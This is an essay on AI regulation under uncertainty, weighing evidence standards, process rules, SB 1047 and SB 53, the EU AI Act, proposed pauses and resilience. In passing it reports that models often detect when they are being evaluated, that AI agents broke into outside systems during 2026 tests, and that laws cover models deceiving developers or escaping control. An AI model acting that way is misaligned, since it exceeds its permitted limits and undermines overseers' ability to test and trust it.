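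Suppose 20 of every 1,000 would-be attackers succeed with the internet alone and 25 succeed with a new model. The model's marginal risk is 5 in 1,000, and a regulator who attributes all 25 successes to the model will overestimate what a ban would achieve. But marginal risk depends on the baseline. If each new model adds another 5 and the regulator always compares it with the previous model, the increase will look small every time, yet after ten models 70 attackers in 1,000 will succeed. The baseline has to stay fixed at the tools people had before AI.

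The investor Martin Casado set a stricter condition, writing that governments should depart from existing law only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems" (quoted by Casper and colleagues). In 2019, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund, published *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued that precaution would make AI more expensive, slow its adoption and weaken the United States against foreign competitors. They preferred the innovation principle, with rules aimed at specific harms.

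A good argument for requiring strong evidence before regulating AI is that people who lose from unnecessary rules seldom know it, as when a rule prevents a diagnostic tool that would have helped a patient from being built. But a high standard of proof favors whichever policy is already in place. In 2024 the newsletter Transformer observed that many people calling for evidence-based policy already doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that their demand implied leaving such risks out of the law until more was known about them.

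Bommasani and his co-authors also proposed a blueprint that matches policy responses to possible findings, such as a specific dangerous capability, before anyone knows what the findings will be. This could appeal to both sides. Suppose safeguards cost 10 and would prevent damage of 50 if the next models have a dangerous capability, and a test for that capability costs 1. The table shows what two legislators who disagree about how likely the capability is would expect to gain from each policy.

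| | Legislator who thinks it 5% likely | Legislator who thinks it 60% likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Require safeguards now** | −7.5 | 20 |
| **Require them only if a perfect test finds the capability** | 1 | 23 |
| **Require them only if a test that misses half finds it** | 0 | 11 |

With a perfect test, both legislators prefer the conditional rule. With the poor test, the doubtful legislator gains nothing from the rule, and the worried one would rather act at once. The worried legislator prefers the rule only if the test catches at least seven-eighths of dangerous models. Such an agreement therefore depends on how good the tests are, and models' behavior in tests still doesn't reliably predict their behavior in use.

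### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues replied in 2025 that the existing evidence on AI is biased, so a strict standard of proof would systematically neglect some dangers. They attribute the bias to company secrecy, industry funding, and the fact that some harms are easier to measure than others. For example, testers can easily check whether a model insults an ethnic group, and developers train their models not to. But the same models still describe members of different groups in subtly different ways, which is harder to detect. One review they cite found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability.

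A good safety record is weak evidence that a technology won't fail suddenly. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. A spacecraft with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would complete nine flights 39 percent of the time.

Their main proposal depends on a distinction between two sorts of rules. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry. *Process* rules govern how developers go about it, as a nutrition label does. Casper and his co-authors accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately. They list 15 goals, which amount to:

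- a government institute to study AI, and a register of frontier models,
- written records of each model's purpose, risks, safety plan, security, computing power and shutdown procedures,
- risk assessments by the developer and by an independent party, with monitoring after release,
- publication of these records with sensitive details removed, and a power for courts to compare them with other developers' records, and
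- labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports.

By their February 2025 count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and partly adopted five more. The United States had fully adopted one, an institute.

The proposal also addresses a perverse incentive. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down a product's dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. A company that follows this advice has a reason not to look for dangers. If every developer has to assess its models and keep the results, a company that looks carefully for dangers is no longer at a disadvantage.

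Casper and colleagues expect two objections. The first is that the rules would be burdensome. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. That answers the objection for those developers but not for small ones, so the rules need a size threshold. The second objection is that disclosure would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that it would do so only if the information persuaded legislators, which is a proper use of evidence.

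A more serious difficulty is that governments may not act on the evidence they have. Britain accepted in 1931 that asbestos scarred the lungs but took nearly seventy years to ban it. A government could also collect reports on AI indefinitely instead of deciding what to do, much as the tobacco companies kept calling for more research. Such delay is harder if the government states in advance how it would respond to a given finding, as in the blueprint.

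Casper and his co-authors ask readers to guess which of three unlabeled quotations comes from the tobacco debate, which from the climate debate and which from the letter members of Congress wrote against SB 1047. The quotations do sound alike, but an honest skeptic would use the same words, so the exercise shows only that the argument can be misused.

The two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. In their 2024 article, Bommasani and colleagues also support transparency, incident reporting and perhaps a register of capable models, but they don't specify which of these a government should make compulsory or define "highly committal". SB 1047 consisted mostly of process rules, but its ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model was substantive, and people who agreed about the evidence could still disagree about how to classify the bill.

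### California's second attempt

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders to oversee a study of how the state should regulate AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 article, was one of its two lead writers, yet the report defines evidence much more broadly than many opponents of SB 1047 had. Its definition includes historical comparisons, computer models, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues point out that people can predict the great harm a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode.

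The nuclear example shows that a prediction can be good enough to act on, but not that predictions about AI are. Physicists had a well-tested theory of how atoms split, and no comparable theory exists for advanced AI. A broader definition of evidence is therefore useful only if officials also judge how reliable each piece of evidence is.

Bommasani and colleagues chose their historical comparisons knowing how each had turned out, a limitation shared by the European Environment Agency's case histories. Their examples include the tobacco and oil industries, where companies misled the public, and the early internet, where design choices made security problems hard to fix later. They balance these with rules that worked well, such as seat belt requirements and building codes, and say that they don't mean to attribute tobacco companies' motives to AI companies.

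Simulated disasters can provide another kind of evidence. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could show what a particular disaster would cost and who would pay, but much less about how likely it is, because insurers with no past cases to draw on would have to start from a guess.

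The report also describes changes in the nine months since the veto. One OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test in their own field, and researchers found that models could often detect when they were being evaluated. The later laboratory trial with novices is a reason to interpret the virology score cautiously. Still, legislators who had asked for more evidence in 2024 had more by mid-2025.

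The report did not endorse any bill. On September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which follows many of the report's suggestions and took effect in January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
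| **Safety plan** | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | The same |
| **Outside assessment** | Audit every year | None required, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| **Release** | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No prohibition |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

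SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It is mostly an evidence-seeking law. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks and what they found. A missing assessment would therefore be visible, which partly fixes the problem of companies keeping silent about tests.

SB 53 lets developers set their own safety standards and then holds them to what they wrote, so a company with a vague plan can comply more easily than one with a precise plan. It also defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if the model uses it against its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-ins by AI agents during tests in 2026 injured nobody, so developers may not have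 had to report them. A law intended to provide early warning should require developers to report near misses, which are more common than disasters and often have the same causes.

### What the EU AI Act treats as risk and what it treats with precaution

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is often called risk-based because it sorts uses of AI into tiers. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. It sets detailed rules for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, and imposes light duties or none on most others. But parts of the Act reverse the burden of proof, as the strong version of the precautionary principle does.

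| Part of the Act | Basis for the rule | Who has to show what | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Banned uses** | Type of use | Nobody has to show harm in the particular case | Since February 2025 |
| **High-risk uses** | Type of use | The provider must show that it meets the requirements before selling the system | Postponed from August 2026 |
| **Most capable general-purpose models** | Mainly the computing power used in training | The law presumes a "systemic risk" unless the provider shows otherwise | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

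The rule in the last row is based on the most precautionary reasoning. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes that the model could harm society on a large scale. Unless the developer successfully rebuts this, it must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the strong version of the precautionary principle does, but its remedies are much milder than a ban, so a false positive does relatively little harm.

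The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The rules for high-risk uses have moved more slowly, partly because the standards bodies did not finish the technical standards in time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The delay is odd if evidence is supposed to determine priorities, because researchers have documented discrimination by hiring software, which these rules cover, while the Commission can already enforce duties aimed at catastrophes that have not occurred.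 The reason is largely practical, since only a few companies make the most capable models and many thousands sell or use high-risk systems.

The Act doesn't cover research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This leaves a gap in its coverage of testing, which has produced some of the newest evidence. The 2026 break-ins happened during tests that the developers had meant to keep isolated, or at least within limits. A lawyer could argue that such a test is exempt because of its purpose, or that it is covered because it affected real companies.

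### Prohibition until safety is shown

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the strictest current proposal, a statement on superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay in place at least until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that such AI could be developed safely. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

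A prohibition on superintelligence applies the strong version of the precautionary principle to a single technology, and its narrow scope is its best defense. Stewart's version of the impossibility theorem is a much weaker objection to a rule limited to the very worst outcomes. The prohibition would also leave most of AI's benefits available, since developers could still build systems for medicine or engineering that fall short of superintelligence.

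The main objection is that the prohibition could be hard to lift. If nobody may build a superintelligent system, the evidence that it is safe has to come from weaker systems, and much of the scientific disagreement is about whether results from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Requiring a consensus also gives a large enough minority of scientists a veto, whatever their reasons. The prohibition would also be hard to enforce, because models improve in steps and their abilities are uneven. A developer might sincerely believe its next model will fall short of superintelligence and find out otherwise only after training it.

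### Outside testing and a waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but proposed more limited restrictions in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

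Mandatory testing has support well beyond Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body in September 2026. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes requiring governments to test the most advanced models before release.

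The case for a waiting period is strongest at the step Amodei chose. If AI speeds up AI research, a fault in one model could affect its successors before anyone notices, and a pause gives testers time to find it. Outside testers might find a security flaw within weeks, but Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its own agents' break-ins, so 60 to 90 days may not always be enough. A fixed waiting period is still easier to enforce than a duty to wait until a model is safe, because anyone can check the date.

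David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. That charge is weaker here than it would be against a general license, because the plan targets frontier labs such as Anthropic itself. Competition from abroad is a more serious problem. If a developer with a nine-month lead waited 90 days before each of three successive generations, it could lose the whole lead to a rival that didn't wait. The actual loss would be smaller, since other work could continue during the wait. Still, the plan works much better if several countries adopt it.

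### Faster or slower according to how easily a mistake can be undone

On November 16, 2026, the European Commission's scientific advisers and its ethics advisers published a joint statement, a step the Commission called unusual, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). Like Amodei, the advisers want to control the pace of AI, but they would set it separately for each kind of use. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* recommends that low-risk applications move faster, while deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse get stronger testing and human oversight. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate models without relying on the companies that make them, and to learn from near misses.

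Reversibility is a good criterion, for the reasons Arrow and Fisher gave, and officials can often judge it from how a company releases its model. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs the model on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Two models with the same abilities may therefore deserve different amounts of testing before release.

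The advisers' approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same model may summarize meetings in one office and run a power grid elsewhere. They also call safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for development while recommending a "proportionate, risk-based approach". An absolute requirement doesn't allow weighing, so officials would have to decide which phrase to follow in a hard case.

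### Waiting for signs of harm, with the power to act quickly

Opponents of early rules have a more careful argument than the simple demand for proof. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026), an essay by a chartered engineer writing under a pseudonym, warns that uncertainty can justify restrictions that then preserve the uncertainty. American regulators' long refusal to approve new uses of food irradiation shows that a mistaken restriction can last for decades. The essay adds that designers build a rule's requirements into their systems, so its technical effects may outlast the rule.

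The essay proposes an observatory instead of early rules. The observatory would have access to companies' data, reports of incidents and near misses, and a direct route to authorities that can quickly change or restrict a system. Evidence from tests and near misses would be enough to justify action before anyone was hurt. The 2026 break-ins already justify some intervention by that standard.

This plan itself needs a law, because companies will not reliably hand over embarrassing data unless they have to. A government must therefore impose some duties before it has evidence of harm, and with those duties the observatory looks much like the process rules that Casper and colleagues want. The remaining disagreement is about harms that arrive too fast for anyone to intervene. An observatory could track the spread of a new kind of fraud from week to week, but it couldn't undo the release of a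 model that turned out to help people make biological weapons.

### Resilience when nobody knows the odds

Another group would put less effort into predicting AI's dangers and more into withstanding them. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) presents a guide, written with the support of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, that suggests reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread and keeping the ability to adapt as knowledge improves. Britain's AI minister has likewise called on countries to strengthen their defenses, according to *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026).

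Resilience helps against dangers from any source. A hospital that can run on paper for a week will cope with a cyberattack whether or not the attacker used AI, so preparing is useful even if the warnings about AI prove wrong. Resilience also helps against ignorance, because a hospital can prepare for a failure without knowing its cause. Régis and colleagues note that AI is spreading in any case. The share of firms using it in the wealthy countries of the OECD rose from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025.

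In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give resilience a larger role and call it the most neglected defense. They position themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. In their view, AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They conclude that governments have time to reform their institutions and should use it. The forecasting record gives them some support, since economic effects have lagged behind capabilities.

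Their reasoning is less reassuring about misuse and accidents. A company may need years to reorganize its work around AI, but a criminal can use it right away, and the agents that broke into outside systems didn't need those organizations to have adopted AI. Relying on resilience could also let developers release risky products while hospitals and small businesses pay for defenses against harm they didn't cause. And a society can't recover from extinction, so people who take that danger seriously will want prevention as well.

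### Whether international law already requires precaution

All these proposals assume that governments are free to choose. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that they aren't, because international law already obliges them to regulate AI's threat to human survival. The argument runs as follows:

1. Experts generally agree that the chance of AI causing human extinction is not zero, though nobody knows how large it is.
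2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so a lack of scientific certainty doesn't excuse inaction against serious or irreversible harm.
3. Under human rights law, states must take active steps to protect life.
4. States must therefore take action to reduce the threat of extinction from AI.

Whether international law requires states to take precautions over AI is in dispute. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's judges declined to decide whether precaution was a principle of international law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a "trend" toward making it part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A trend falls short of an established rule, and the chamber was dealing with seabed mining. Custom also requires states to behave consistently because they believe the law demands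 it, which few have done over AI. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the participating governments affirm a "common responsibility" to build safe AI. This political commitment is, on its own, weak evidence that states consider themselves legally bound.

The third step is better supported. In January 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy had failed to protect the lives of people near Naples, where criminals had dumped and burned toxic waste for decades. It held that uncertainty about the precise effects on each person's health did not excuse Italy's failure. This is probably the most helpful precedent for Druzin and colleagues, but the general danger in that case was real and well known, whereas the existence of the danger from AI is still in question.

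The first step, that the chance of disaster is above zero, is too weak to support the rest of the argument. Requiring precaution on that basis leads to the paralysis Sunstein describes, since a ban on AI would also carry some chance of disaster. In the Pfizer case, a European court required more than a purely hypothetical risk, and the law of the sea chamber referred to "plausible indications" of danger. Advocates could better meet that standard by citing evidence from tests and incidents than by arguing only that the probability is above zero.

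Even if all four steps succeeded, they would require few specific actions. Under the best-known statement of the principle, states should take cost-effective measures according to their capabilities, so a government with a testing institute and an incident register could say that it had complied. Most countries also could not take the largest AI powers to court, because neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The claim that existing laws don't address the threat is also out of date. SB 53 covers models that escape their developers' control, and the AI Act's preamble mentions problems of keeping models under human control.

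The argument is more useful in politics than in court. Most states agreed in the Rio Declaration not to use a lack of scientific certainty as an excuse for delaying action on environmental harm. When a government says it is waiting for certainty about AI, critics can ask why that excuse should be acceptable here.

### Where AI differs from chemicals

Most precautionary law was developed for pollutants, and three differences limit how well it applies to AI. The most obvious is speed. Unlike a limit on benzene, a threshold for AI can become outdated before a legislature meets again. The California report notes that by early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that a given level of performance took less computing power than before, so more capable models could fall below a threshold based on training compute. To address this, SB 53 directs a state agency to review the law's definitions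 every year, but the agency can only recommend changes to the legislature.

The second difference is competition between states. When the United States took lead out of gasoline, American air became cleaner whatever other countries did. If one country stops building a dangerous AI model and another builds it, both remain exposed. Suppose the developer in each of two countries has a 2 percent chance of causing a worldwide disaster. If one stops, the total risk falls from about 4 percent to 2, provided the other developer's risk stays the same. That risk might rise to 5 percent if the remaining developer was the more careless of the two and now faces less pressure to prove itself safe, so stopping would have increased the total risk. It might equally fall to 1 percent, because a developer without a close rival can take more time.

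Competition with foreign rivals is an argument only against rules that slow a country down, though politicians often cite it as a reason to reject any rule. Reporting an incident or protecting a model from theft takes a developer little time. Better security even helps a country keep its lead by making its models harder for rivals to steal and copy.

The third difference is the benefits people lose by waiting. People could replace a fluorocarbon spray with a pump and hardly notice, but a general-purpose technology may have thousands of valuable uses, many without a substitute. Suppose a new model would prevent 1,000 deaths a month through better medical diagnosis. A three-month delay would then lead to 3,000 deaths that the model could have prevented. To save more lives than are lost, the delay would have to lower the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by more than 0.3 percentage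 points. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, a reduction of about one in 2.7 million would be enough. Two officials who agree about the medical benefits can therefore disagree about the delay if only one of them counts extinction as a possible outcome.
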